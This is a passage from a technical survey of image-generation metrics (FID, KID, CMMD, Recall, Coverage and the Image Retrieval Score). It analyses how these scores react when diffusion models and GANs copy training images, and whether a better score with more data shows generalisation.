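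KID falls by a larger factor than FID as the number of copied images grows from 64 to 50,000, but small errors in image quality can outweigh this fall. An error of about 0.19 standard deviations in the mean of every feature would raise KID as much as reducing the set from 50,000 images to 64, compared with about 1.3 standard deviations for FID. This difference between the metrics should be smaller with real Inception features, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions, which lowers FID's penalty.

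If a network trained on more images starts to produce new but flawed ones, its KID could get worse even though it can produce a larger set of images.

### CMMD

Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, proposed CMMD, which uses the same estimator as KID with different features and a different kernel. The features come from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million images with accompanying text, and each feature vector has length 1. The kernel is Gaussian:

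$$K(x, y) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = 10$$

They evaluated Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, with different numbers of images from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. FID needed more than 20,000 images for a reliable estimate, whereas CMMD was consistent even with small sets. *MSW* (2026) gives figures for a similar test, as percentages of each score's value with 30,000 images:

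| Images | FID | CMMD |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 494% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 300% | 98% |
| 5,000 | 177% | 100% |

FID's excess falls from 394% to 200% when the number of images doubles, close to the $1/M$ pattern Chong and Forsyth described. CMMD has no such trend, as expected of an unbiased estimator.

CMMD is also fast to compute. For 30,000 images with 2,048 features each, Jayasumana and colleagues measured 0.07 seconds for a kernel distance and 7 seconds for a Fréchet distance. The kernel distance needs more arithmetic, but most of it can run in parallel. On parallel hardware, evaluators no longer need small subsets to save time.

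Removing the sampling bias doesn't guarantee that a score agrees with people. Jayasumana and colleagues compared the text-to-image model Muse with a version that stopped refining its images early. Human raters preferred the full model in 92.5% of comparisons. On all four scores in the table, lower is better:

| Version of Muse | FID | Extrapolated FID | KID | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 21.40 | 20.16 | 0.0105 | 0.721 |
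| Stopped early | 18.42 | 17.19 | 0.0080 | 0.951 |

Only CMMD agreed with the raters. Extrapolation left the gap in FID almost unchanged, and KID is unbiased, so sampling bias can't explain the disagreement. The other three scores all use Inception features, which are a more likely cause.

CMMD scores are 1,000 times the squared discrepancy, so 0.721 stands for 0.000721. *Why Flat Drafts Stay Flat* (2026) uses the same factor, kernel width and unit-length features. With these settings, CMMD cannot exceed about 40, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is at most 4, which keeps the kernel between $e^{-0.02} \approx 0.980$ and 1. Jayasumana and colleagues give a much looser upper limit of 2 before scaling, or 2,000 after it.

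This narrow range also limits the penalty for copying. Since $A = 1$ and $B$ is at least 0.980, a model that copies $N$ images has an expected CMMD of at most $1{,}000 \times 0.0198/N$, or $19.8/N$. We can roughly halve this bound because the average of $x^\top x'$ over independent images is the squared length of their mean vector, which can't be negative. The average squared distance is therefore at most 2, which gives a limit of about $9.95/N$.

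A model that only repeated 14 randomly chosen COCO photographs would thus have an average CMMD of at most 0.71, better than the full Muse model's 0.721.

In their *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (2024), Jayasumana and colleagues prefer the Gaussian kernel to KID's cubic one because it responds to averages of products of any number of features. For CLIP vectors, however, CMMD is approximately 9.9 times the squared distance between the two mean vectors, and all the other terms together can add at most 0.1. A few copied photographs can therefore score well if their average CLIP vector is close to that of real images.

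## How Recall and Coverage depend on repeated images and sample size

FID and KID are built from averages, but Recall and Coverage depend only on which images lie closest to which, so repeated images affect them differently. In Recall, copies of an image take the place of other images among its nearest neighbours, while a second copy has no effect on Coverage.

### Balls of radius zero

In Recall, the ball around each generated image extends to its $k$-th nearest generated neighbour. Suppose a memorising model produces the same training image $c$ times in one batch. Each copy then has $c - 1$ neighbours at distance zero. If $c$ is greater than $k$, the $k$ nearest neighbours are all copies, so the ball has radius zero. It can contain only a real image identical to the copy, so if the reference images are held out from training, it covers none of them.

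Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use $k = 3$ and $M = 50{,}000$. With these settings, a model that stores 64 images produces each of them about 781 times, with a standard deviation of about 28. The chance that any image appears three times or fewer is negligible, so all 50,000 balls have radius zero and Recall is 0. A model that produced only one image would get the same score.

With more stored images, the number of copies of each image approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\lambda = M/N$, so an image appears $c$ times with probability $e^{-\lambda}\lambda^c/c!$. Only images that appear one to three times have a ball with a positive radius.

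| Stored images $N$ | Average copies | Images with 1–3 copies | Images with 4 or more | Balls containing a held-out image, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 781 | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| 4,096 | 12.2 | 8 | 4,088 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 2,583 | 7,350 | 0.27 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 30,657 | 949 | 1.84 |
| 500,000 | 0.1 | 47,579 | 2 | 2.85 |
| Perfect generator | – | 50,000 | 0 | 3 |

The last column counts identical balls once, and for a perfect generator it is always exactly $k$. A held-out image and the other $M - 1$ generated images are independent draws from the same distribution, so the held-out image is among the $k$ nearest to a given generated image with probability $k/M$. Summing this probability over the $M$ balls gives $k$. Repetition lowers the average because copies take up places among the $k$ neighbours, so each ball covers fewer different images.

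Recall is the probability that a real image lies in at least one ball, so it cannot exceed the average number of balls that contain a real image. When 50,000 generated images are scored, a model that copies 4,096 photographs therefore has a Recall of at most about 0.002. If only 4,096 were scored, each photograph would appear once on average, and a held-out image would lie in an average of 1.84 balls. Generating more images lowers the Recall of a memorising model, eventually to 0, whereas for a perfect generator the average number of balls stays at 3.

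A Recall of 0 is arguably correct, since a finite set of images has probability zero under a continuous distribution, but the score reaches 0 only because images are repeated. If a model produced each of its 50,000 training images exactly once, the batch would be an ordinary sample of real photographs, and its expected Recall would equal a perfect generator's. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' view that Recall rises with training size because it is sensitive to diversity, not because it measures generalisation.

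The choice of reference images can change Recall from 0 to 1. If the evaluator compares the copies of 64 images with those same 64 images, the zero-radius ball around each copy contains its original, because the formula includes points whose distance equals the radius. Recall is then 1. With the strict inequality that Naeem and colleagues use in one of their derivations, it would be 0.

### How two images can cover everything

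Thanh-Tung and Tran (2020), in *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models*, found that a model needs to copy only two training images to score as well on Recall as if it had copied all of them.

Suppose a model produces only two images, one copy each of the two training images that are farthest apart. With $k = 1$, each is the other's nearest neighbour, so both balls have a radius equal to the distance between them. No training image is farther than this from either one, so each ball contains the whole training set, and almost certainly nearly all held-out images if the training set is large. For example, if the training images are at 0, 2, 4 and 9 on a line, the model copies 0 and 9, and a ball of radius 9 around either point contains all four. Recall is therefore 1, and Precision is also 1 because both outputs are real photographs.

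With $k = 3$, two outputs are not enough, since neither has three neighbours. With two or three copies of each image, the third neighbour is the other image, and Recall against held-out images is about 1. With four copies of each, the third neighbour is another copy, so every ball has radius zero and Recall falls to 0.

In a batch of 50,000, two images produced equally often would each appear about 25,000 times and score 0. An uneven batch avoids this if it contains one copy of a randomly chosen training image $x$ and 49,999 copies of $y$, the training image farthest from $x$. The nearest neighbours of $x$ are then all copies of $y$, so its ball reaches to $y$ and contains every training image. A held-out image falls outside the ball only if it is farther from $x$ than every other training image is, which has probability $1/N$ for $N$ training images. With 50,000 training images, the expected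 Recall is 0.99998. A model that produced $x$ with probability 1/50,000 and $y$ otherwise would get this score in about 61% of batches, those in which $x$ appears one to three times.

So Recall can be nearly 1 for two images and nearly 0 for 4,096. It depends on how far apart the images are and how often they repeat, and it does not measure how many there are.

In a less contrived case, Thanh-Tung and Tran trained GANs on handwritten digits with a learning rate deliberately set too high, so that training would collapse. One of these GANs had a Recall of 1 despite its very poor images. They conclude that Recall works well for models that spread their images evenly among the real ones, but not for models that produce many outliers.

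### The expected Coverage of a memorising model

Coverage puts the balls around the real images, so copies can't shrink them.

Suppose that $n$ different training images appear in the batch, and that they and the $R$ reference images are independent draws from the true distribution. Choose one reference image and rank all the others by their distance from it: $R - 1$ real images and $n$ copied ones. The chosen image's ball contains no copy only if the $k$ nearest are all reference images. Every ordering is equally likely, so the nearest is a reference image with probability $(R-1)/(R+n-1)$, the next with probability $(R-2)/(R+n-2)$, and so on. This gives

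$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Coverage}] = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{R-j}{R+n-j} \approx 1 - \left(\frac{R}{R+n}\right)^{k}$$

Naeem and colleagues derived this formula for a perfect generator, with the number of generated images in place of $n$. It applies to copying because the proof requires only that the images be independent draws from the true distribution, not that they be new.

| Different images in the batch, $n$ | Coverage, $R = 50{,}000$ | Coverage, $R = 10{,}000$ |
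|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 4,096 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 50,000 | 0.97 | 0.9999 |

These values are for $k = 5$. Every model in the table only copies training images, yet Coverage ranges from almost 0 to almost 1. A perfect generator scored with $M = R = 50{,}000$ also has an expected Coverage of 0.97, so Coverage can't distinguish it from a model that produces each of 50,000 training images once.

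If the memorising model draws its 50,000 outputs at random, only about 31,600 different images appear and its expected Coverage is 0.91. With 500,000 outputs, its expected Coverage rises to 0.97 and a perfect generator's rises to 0.99999. Generating more images does not raise the memorising model's Coverage further. Copying therefore lowers Coverage only slightly here, by about 0.06 with 50,000 outputs and 0.03 with 500,000.

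The reference size matters more. A model that copies 4,096 images has a Coverage of 0.33 with 50,000 reference images and 0.82 with 10,000, because fewer reference images lie farther apart, so the ball around each one is larger. Coverage values computed with different reference sizes $R$ can't be compared across papers.

*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) points out that Coverage also lets a few generated images cover a dense region by lying in many balls at once. The paper proposes Clipped Coverage, which gives a real image full credit only if its ball contains at least $k$ generated images, and partial credit for fewer. It then rescales the score to fall in proportion to the share of bad images, so if 30% of an otherwise perfect batch is bad, the score should be 0.7. This makes the score easier to interpret, but the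 count in each ball includes duplicates, so five copies of one image count as much as five different images.

### Choosing the sample size and k

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues reported that the number of images affects Precision and Recall only weakly, much as it does FID. They used 50,000 images because that was already standard for FID. Both scores rose with $k$, reaching 0 if it was too small and 1 if it was too large. They chose $k = 3$ because it avoided both limits for most of the datasets and GANs they tried.

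Those tests used generators that almost never repeat an image, so they don't contradict the strong effect of sample size on a memorising model. For Coverage, Naeem and colleagues chose the settings from their formula instead. With equal numbers of real and generated images, a perfect generator's expected Coverage approaches $1 - 1/2^k$, so $k = 5$ with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images gives about 0.969, above their target of 0.95. They found no comparable formula for Recall, because the probability that a real image lies in one ball depends on whether it lies in another. In their experiments, a perfect generator's Recall also differed between 64-dimensional Gaussian vectors and the features of face photographs, whereas its Coverage was the same for both.

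Räisä and colleagues tested the effect of sample size when the real and generated distributions differ. They drew the two datasets from cubes that share 20% of their volume, in numbers of dimensions ranging from low to high, so Recall and Coverage should both be 0.2. None of the six diversity scores they tested came close to that value. When both datasets grew together, none of the scores had levelled off by 1,000 data points, and many were still changing at around 10,000.

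The geometry suggests why. In 64 dimensions, two cubes with sides of length 1 overlap by 20% if one is shifted relative to the other by 0.025 along every dimension. The total shift is about 0.2, while two random points in a cube are typically 3.3 apart. A point's nearest neighbours are also much farther away than 0.2, so balls large enough to reach them can't be used to detect that 80% of each cube's volume lies outside the overlap.

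Sykes, Simon and Rabin (2024), in *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models*, describe a related problem with two Gaussians that have different means. A Gaussian gives some probability to every region, so the two supports are the same and the true Recall is 1 however far apart the means are. Measured Recall falls as the means separate, but only because a finite sample misses the tails. Researchers usually present this fall as evidence that the score works. Sykes et al. also note that using the same images to construct the balls and to test coverage biases these scores downwards, and they recommend splitting the images into two groups.

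In *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) return to the choice of $k$. They prove that a nearest-neighbour estimate related to Coverage converges to the true value if the images are split and $k$ grows with the sample size, but more slowly. They make $k$ proportional to the square root of the number of images.

For a sample of 50,000, the square root is about 224, far more than 3 or 5. Using $k = 224$ in the ordinary scores would make copying harder to notice. A model that copies 64 images would have an expected Coverage of 0.25 instead of 0.006. For Recall, a model that copies 4,096 images produces each about 12 times, so each ball would reach roughly 18 other photographs instead of having radius zero. A held-out image would then lie in about 18 balls on average. Convergence concerns ever larger samples and doesn't guarantee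 a useful score at 50,000.

### Outliers

An outlier among the generated images is far from all its neighbours, so it has a large ball. In Recall, this ball can contain many real images that look nothing like it. Naeem and colleagues argue that this is a practical problem because generators often produce varied but unrealistic images. The GAN with a Recall of 1 is an extreme case, and the single copy of $x$ in the uneven batch works the same way.

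Coverage avoids the problem because its balls don't depend on the generated images, so a generated outlier can at most fall into some of them. Räisä and colleagues tested both metrics on 1,000 real and 1,000 generated points from Gaussians with different means. When they added a single outlier, Recall failed the test and Coverage passed.

Recall rewards exaggerated variety because it depends on generated outliers. For this reason, *VideoMDM* (2026), which generates human movement instead of images, replaces Recall with a variant that measures neighbour distances in the real data. This variant has the same formula as Coverage.

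Coverage is instead vulnerable to outliers among the real images. A real outlier has a large ball, so a generated image can fall inside it without resembling the outlier. Each real image contributes only $1/R$ to the score, so a mislabelled or corrupted photograph in the reference set can raise Coverage by at most 0.0001 when $R = 10{,}000$, apart from its effect on its neighbours' balls.

### High-dimensional features

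Image features have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where distances behave differently than in two dimensions. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023), in *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, show the effect on Recall and Coverage with a simple example. The real images lie on the surface of a sphere of radius $b$, and the generated images on the surface of a sphere of radius $a$ with the same centre. If the radii differ, the surfaces don't meet, so both scores should be 0.

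In many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular. By Pythagoras' theorem, two generated images are therefore about $a\sqrt{2}$ apart, while a generated image and a real one are about $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$ apart. A real image lies inside a generated image's ball if

$$\sqrt{a^2 + b^2} \le a\sqrt{2}, \quad \text{that is, if } b \le a$$

Recall is therefore close to 1 if the generated sphere is larger than the real one and close to 0 if it is smaller. Coverage uses balls of radius $b\sqrt{2}$ around the real images, which reverses the result. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed prove the Recall result as the number of dimensions grows, provided that the number of images doesn't grow exponentially with it. With 2,048 features, no dataset is large enough to violate this condition.

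The same asymmetry appears with photographs. They changed the contrast of CIFAR-10 and celebrity training images, then compared them with unaltered test images. Images with twice the normal contrast looked badly over-exposed, but they always had higher Recall than washed-out images with 0.4 times the normal contrast. Both sets were altered copies of the same kind of photographs and equally varied. A generator can therefore raise its Recall by exaggerating contrast, without producing anything new.

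Their remedy, symRecall, is the smaller of Recall and Coverage. It works for two spheres because one of the scores is always near 0. In Räisä and colleagues' tests, symRecall was the only diversity score to pass the sphere test, but it failed many simpler tests. It also fails when the real data lie on two spheres. In *GICDM*, Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) put 60% of the real data on one sphere and 40% on another, then swapped the radii and proportions for the generated data. The real and generated sets did not overlap, but every standard score they tested, including symRecall, was above 0 in high dimensions.

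They attribute many such failures to hubness. In high-dimensional data, a few points, called hubs, are among the nearest neighbours of many others, while some points are not among the nearest neighbours of any. With Gaussian data, the hubs are the points slightly closer to the centre. Removing them doesn't help, since the next most central points become hubs instead. A larger sample doesn't help either, because hubness is caused by some regions being denser than others.

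Hubness affects Recall even for a perfect generator. When $k = 3$, a real image lies in three balls on average, but a few images can lie in hundreds of balls while many lie in none. If the number of balls per image followed a Poisson distribution with mean 3, Recall would be $1 - e^{-3} \approx 0.95$. Recall tends to be lower when the balls are spread more unevenly across images.

Hubs do not change a perfect generator's expected Coverage, because its formula holds in any number of dimensions. But Salvy and colleagues find that generated hubs can raise Coverage when the real and generated distributions differ, since each hub falls into the balls of many real images. The expected values calculated earlier for copied images also assume that the model copies a random selection, and a model that copied only hubs could reach the same Coverage with fewer images.

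Their correction, GICDM, repeatedly divides the distance between two real images by a measure of how close each is to its own neighbours, until all real images have the same average distance to their neighbours. It then places the generated images relative to this corrected set. The scores for the two-sphere example returned to 0. The correction deals with distorted neighbourhoods, but an exact copy of a photograph still counts as the closest possible neighbour of the original.

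### The Image Retrieval Score

*Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them* (Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Image Retrieval Score (IRS), which measures only diversity and comes closer to counting images. It matches each generated image to the nearest training image in feature space. The score is the share of training images matched at least once.

This share depends on how many images the model generates, so they estimate what it would be with unlimited images. Suppose the model can find $s$ different training images, each equally often. The probability that $M$ generated images find exactly $u$ of them is

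$$P(u \mid M, s) = \frac{S(M, u)\, s!}{(s-u)!\, s^{M}}$$

where $S(M, u)$, a Stirling number of the second kind, is the number of ways to divide $M$ images into $u$ non-empty groups. They choose the $s$ that makes the observed $u$ most probable and divide it by $N$. If ten generated images find the same training image three times, for example, $s$ is probably small. This is why the method needs fewer images than FID.

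Real images don't reach 100% on this score either, so Dombrowski and colleagues divide a generator's score by the score of held-out real images. In a heart ultrasound test, 1,277 real frames matched 1,159 of 7,465 training videos, which gives an estimate of 86%. Generated frames matched only 692 videos, for an estimate of 12.3%. The adjusted score is $12.3/86$, or 14.3%.

They blame the shortfall for real images on the networks that supply the features. With twice as many real images as training images, the ideal share of training images found was 86.5%, but the nine networks they tried on ImageNet reached between 41% and 73%, depending on the network and the distance measure. Part of this gap would exist even with perfect features, because the formula assumes that every training image is equally easy to find. A training image with few close neighbours is the nearest one for a larger region,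 so it is easier to find. If images had a single feature, spread evenly along a line, only 75% of the training images would be found in this test. Hubness would lower the share further.

When whole classes were removed from a set of real ImageNet photographs, the adjusted score fell roughly in line with the number of classes remaining. It reached 100% when all classes were present. Recall levelled off at about 0.8. Coverage was much too high when few classes remained, and it levelled off at 0.97, the expected value for a perfect generator when $k = 5$ and $M = R$.

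The score also separated generators that other metrics rated as nearly equal. These are results for EDM-2, a family of diffusion models trained on ImageNet, from the smallest to the largest:

| Model | FID | Recall | Coverage | Adjusted IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM-2-XS | 3.79 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| EDM-2-M | 3.30 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| EDM-2-XL | 2.92 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| EDM-2-XXL | 2.87 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

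EDM-2-XL's score of 0.77 was the best of any model they tested, and they interpret it to mean that the model properly learned only 77% of the training data. That is a strong reading, because a model that could find every training image, but found some much more often than others, would also score below 100%.

Unlike Recall, the IRS reflects how much of the training set a memorising model copies. The closest training image to each copy is its original, so a model that copies 64 of 50,000 training images equally often has an unadjusted score of about 0.0013, and one that copies 25,000 has a score of about 0.5. Repeated copies don't distort the estimate, and the distances between the images don't matter.

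But a model that copies the entire training set scores 100%. Dombrowski and colleagues define the ideal case as a model that has memorised every training image and produces them all equally often. After the adjustment, such a model scores higher than new real images do. In the ultrasound test, it would score $1/0.86$, or about 116%, compared with 100% for held-out recordings of real hearts.

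## Does a score that improves with more training data show generalisation?

When researchers train the same kind of model on more images, its FID usually falls and its Recall usually rises. This trend alone doesn't show that the model generalises better, because the scores of a model that only copied its training images would also improve as it had more images to copy. To use the trend as evidence, we need to know when the model stops copying and how its scores change at that point.

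### Students trained on a teacher's images

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Generalization in Diffusion Models via Probability Flow Distance*, an earlier version of their paper on diffusion distillation, tested this with CIFAR-10. Nobody can draw unlimited images from the true distribution of photographs, so they trained one diffusion model, the teacher, and let its distribution stand in for the true one. The other models, the students, trained only on the teacher's images. The experiment went like this:

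1. Train the teacher, a network with 55.7 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 passes through the data.
2. Give the teacher random noise to turn into $N$ training images, and separate noise to turn into 50,000 test images.
3. Train a student on the $N$ images. The smallest training set has 64 images, and each further one is twice as large, up to 65,536.
4. Generate 50,000 images with the student and compare them with the test images.

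The training and test images come from exactly the same distribution, and Zhang and colleagues can use as many as they need, whereas CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 photographs. To check that the substitution did not distort the results, they also trained a 14-million-parameter model on real photographs, and its FID followed a similar trend.

The student copied its training set when trained on 64 images and produced new images when trained on 65,536. Larger students needed more data before they stopped copying. When Zhang and colleagues plotted their results against $N/\sqrt{P}$, where $N$ is the number of training images and $P$ the number of parameters, students of different sizes followed nearly the same curve, so a network four times as large needs about twice as many images to stop copying.

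As the training set grew, FID fell at first, rose to a local peak at about 4,096 images, and then fell again. The students' images were visibly worse at that peak. The paper's appendix reports this drop in quality but wrongly calls FID's trend monotonic.

Zhang and colleagues also tried FD-DINOv2, KID, CMMD, Precision and Recall. They conclude that none of these captured the change from copying to generalising, because the scores also respond to the quality or diversity of the images. Only the two errors they define, the distances from the true distribution and from the training set, tracked the change consistently.

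Their explanation of Recall appears to swap the generated and test sets, which gives Precision instead. This matters because copying affects the two scores very differently. A small set of repeated images can have a Recall of 0, but its Precision does not fall, because each copy is as realistic as any other image from the teacher.

### Would a model that always copied improve as well?

The case against reading the trend as generalisation has four steps:

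1. A model trained on few images copies them.
2. Its outputs therefore contain few different images.
3. FID and Recall are worse when there are few different images, whether those images are copies or new.
4. The scores would therefore improve with $N$ even if the model copied at every training size.

There is good evidence for the first step. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10 for 40,000 passes. They counted an output as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as its second nearest. The share of copies fell from 92% with 1,000 training images to 61% with 2,000, 17% with 4,000 and 9% with 5,000.

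Whether a model copies its training images also depends on how they are labelled and how long it trains. When Gu and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images its own label, more than 65% of the outputs were copies, compared with none for a model without labels. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a student model trained on 4,096 images produced new images after 85 passes through the data, but no longer generalised after 500. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025), which used small greyscale pictures of celebrity faces, copying started later when the training set was larger. With 32,768 faces, the training and test losses were still close after 11 million training steps.

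The second step holds only while nearly all outputs are copies. If 61% of 10,000 outputs are copies of 2,000 training images, the other outputs, about 3,900, may all differ from each other, so the size of the training set no longer limits the number of different images.

The third step follows from the formulas for FID and Recall, provided that the copied images are a fairly random selection. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) tests it directly with a trained network. The CIFAR-10 training set repeated some images many times, and 16,605 of the model's 50,000 outputs were copies. Removing these copies lowered the FID from 26.46 to 4.70, compared with 3.90 for a model trained without duplicates, so the repeated images must have caused most of the increase.

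Real networks do not copy at random, though. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), a model trained on 10,000 celebrity faces reproduced the most typical ones first. Such a model may have a worse FID than one that copies the same number of different images at random, because typical faces vary less than faces in general.

For the fourth step, the table shows the scores a student would get if it copied its training set at every size. We use the same 2,048 uncorrelated features as before and a batch of 50,000 outputs. The last column is the average number of distinct balls that contain a test image, and Recall cannot exceed it.

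| Model | Population FID | Population KID | Balls containing a test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies 64 images | 3,386 | 0.109 | 0 |
| Copies 4,096 images | 275 | 0.0017 | 0.002 |
| Copies 65,536 images | 16 | 0.0001 | 2.06 |
| Perfect generator | 0 | 0 | 3 |

All three scores improve greatly, even though the model never produces a new image. Expected Precision would stay the same, because each copy taken by itself is a random draw from the teacher. FD-DINOv2 uses FID's formula and should fall in the same way. CMMD can fall only slightly, since its average penalty for copying even 64 random images is at most 0.16. With KID and CMMD, a drop in image quality near 4,096 images could therefore easily outweigh the benefit of a larger stock.

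As a control for this step, Zhang and colleagues scored the training set itself against the test images. No student is involved, so an improvement with $N$ can't show that a student has learned anything. FID is certain to improve, because a larger random sample has a lower FID on average.

This control is less suitable for KID and Recall if each training image appears only once, because the penalties in the table come from repeated images. Without repeats, the KID estimate would average zero and a test image would lie in three balls on average, whatever $N$ is. To imitate a model that repeats training images, an evaluator would have to draw 50,000 images from the training set with replacement.

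Trained networks show the effect as well. *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) reports that FID improved as $N$ grew while models were still copying, because a larger set of copied images covered more of the true distribution. Just after copying stopped, when the models began to produce new images, FID worsened, rising to a local peak. The bump that Zhang and colleagues found at 4,096 images fits this pattern.

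Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, found something similar on CIFAR-10. When they increased the training set from 1,000 to 3,000 images, the share of outputs that they class as exact copies fell from 43% to 0.08%, yet FID worsened from 10.46 to 14.73. On photographs of faces, FID improved from 12.26 to 6.42 with the same increase, so the rise in FID doesn't appear in every experiment.

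### Is a small stock of images a failure to generalise?

Anyone who defines generalisation as closeness to the true distribution can object to this argument. The true distribution contains endless different horses and trucks, so a model that can produce only 64 pictures is far from it and should have a poor FID. If the model can produce 65,536 pictures, it is closer to the true distribution, so diversity is part of what FID should measure.

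This objection rules out the claim that FID has nothing to do with generalisation. But under the same definition, a model that only copies its training images also generalises better as its training set grows, because the improvement comes from the extra images, whatever the model has learned.

We can separate the two by checking, as Gulrajani and colleagues proposed, whether each model is closer to the true distribution than its own training set is. By the earlier estimates, copying 10,000 real CIFAR-10 photographs gives a population FID of about 4, and copying 50,000 gives about 0.8. Suppose a model's population FID falls from 6 to 2 as its training set grows from 10,000 to 50,000 images. It improves, but at both sizes it is farther from the true distribution than its training set is. A second model whose FID falls from 3 to 0.5 is closer at both sizes. Its scores would be evidence of generalisation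 in this sense, at least as far as means and covariances can show it, but the improvement alone would not be, since both models improve.

If generalisation means both novelty and fidelity, the objection is weaker. A better FID can be evidence of fidelity, but novelty needs a separate measurement. Marion and Wu made such a measurement for diffusion models trained on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. They took the point where the test loss separates from the training loss as the onset of copying, and recorded each model's best sliced Wasserstein distance before it. This metric compares two sets of feature vectors along many single directions and averages the results.

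Models with more training images reached a lower distance before copying began. Having more images to copy can't explain this, so more data improved fidelity while the outputs were still new. Copying also began later, in proportion to the number of training images $N$. These results support the usual belief that more data helps diffusion models generalise, but they depend on knowing when each model was copying.

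### When more copying goes with a better FID

So far, copying has gone with a high FID, because the models copied few images and the evaluators compared them with many others. Gu and colleagues found the opposite. In their experiments, the settings that led to more copying tended to have a lower FID. One of the settings they varied was weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training:

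| Weight decay | Copies, $N = 1{,}000$ | FID, $N = 1{,}000$ | Copies, $N = 2{,}000$ | FID, $N = 2{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1% | 7.99 | 60.9% | 14.41 |
| 0.001 | 92.1% | 9.37 | 58.4% | 12.75 |
| 0.01 | 89.1% | 13.47 | 35.9% | 17.02 |
| 0.05 | 13.8% | 41.08 | 0.03% | 51.70 |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 63.78 | 0% | 48.21 |

The choice of reference images explains much of this. Gu and colleagues compared 10,000 outputs with the same 1,000 or 2,000 images that the model had trained on. A model that copies its training set perfectly therefore has a population FID of 0, however small the training set. This also reverses the effect of training-set size. Without weight decay, FID rose from 7.99 to 14.41 when the training set doubled, because the model copied less of it. Zhang and colleagues used separate test images, and models trained on the smallest sets had a high FID.

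Image quality also affects FID. Strong weight decay can damage a network, which would then have a poor FID against any reference set. Gu and colleagues separated quality from copying more clearly in another test. Researchers usually generate images with a running average of a network's weights from recent training steps, which removes some visual flaws. When Gu and colleagues switched off this averaging for the model trained on 2,000 images, the share of copies barely changed, from 60.9% to 59.2%, but FID worsened from 14.41 to 22.39. True class labels also led to a lower FID than random labels, with about the same amount of copying.

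The same tendency appeared in an image-generation competition. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) compared the FIDs of 500 legitimate entries with the distance between their images and the training data. The correlation was above 0.95, so models with a better FID tended to produce images closer to the training set. Some correlation is unavoidable, since realistic images are closer to real photographs than noise is, but it remained high among the top 100 entries, whose quality people could barely tell apart.

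If the reference set is much larger than the training set, FID should rise again once a model starts copying its training images. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) trained a diffusion model on 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and computed its FID against all 60,000 images in the dataset. FID fell until the model began to copy, then gradually rose as the outputs lost diversity.

More copying can therefore improve FID, worsen it or leave it almost unchanged, depending on how many images the model copies and what the evaluator compares them with. Shah and colleagues changed the training method so that a model learns to remove heavy noise from permanently noisy versions of its training images, and sees the clean versions only when it learns to remove light noise. The model still learns fine detail from the clean images, but has less chance to memorise whole pictures. With 300 CIFAR-10 images, the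 new method had an FID of 23.91 and the standard method 25.1, although exact copies made up 9.6% of the new method's outputs and 56.6% of the standard method's.

### Why held-out images rarely expose copying

In most of machine learning, researchers detect memorisation by comparing a model's performance on training and held-out data. It seems natural to do the same here by calculating FID twice, once against the training images and once against test images. A model that copies should score better against the training images.

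Marion and Wu compared generated images with both the training and test images. In their main example, a network with about 93 million parameters was trained on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images and first produced new images, then copies. Throughout training, they found little or no difference between its FIDs against the two sets, and the sliced Wasserstein distances also agreed. Both measures fell, rose and fell again. Overfitting to the training images would have made the training and test curves separate, so it can't explain the rise, and Marion and Wu leave the cause open.

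They explain the agreement with the triangle inequality, which limits how much two distances from the same point can differ. FID is a squared distance, so the inequality applies to its square root. For generated images $g$,

$$\left|\sqrt{\mathrm{FID}(g, \text{train})} - \sqrt{\mathrm{FID}(g, \text{test})}\right| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{FID}(\text{train}, \text{test})}$$

The training and test images come from the same distribution, so the right-hand side should be small. The model's distance to the training set is then nearly the same as its distance to the test set, whether its images are new or copied. Marion and Wu conclude that none of the standard scores they tracked can separate novelty from fidelity.

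The argument is sound for very large sets, but the limit can be loose at ordinary sizes. In Gulrajani and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, the right-hand side is $\sqrt{5.63}$, or about 2.4. Their GAN had an FID of 38.6 against the training images, so the inequality allows an FID between about 15 and 74 against the test images. The actual value was also 38.6. The inequality doesn't require such a close match, and a more likely reason for it is that the GAN's errors had little to do with which photographs were in each set.

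A copier's errors depend on which photographs are in the training set. In the same comparison, the copied training set had a much lower FID against the training images than against the test images, although most of that gap comes from the small size of the test set.

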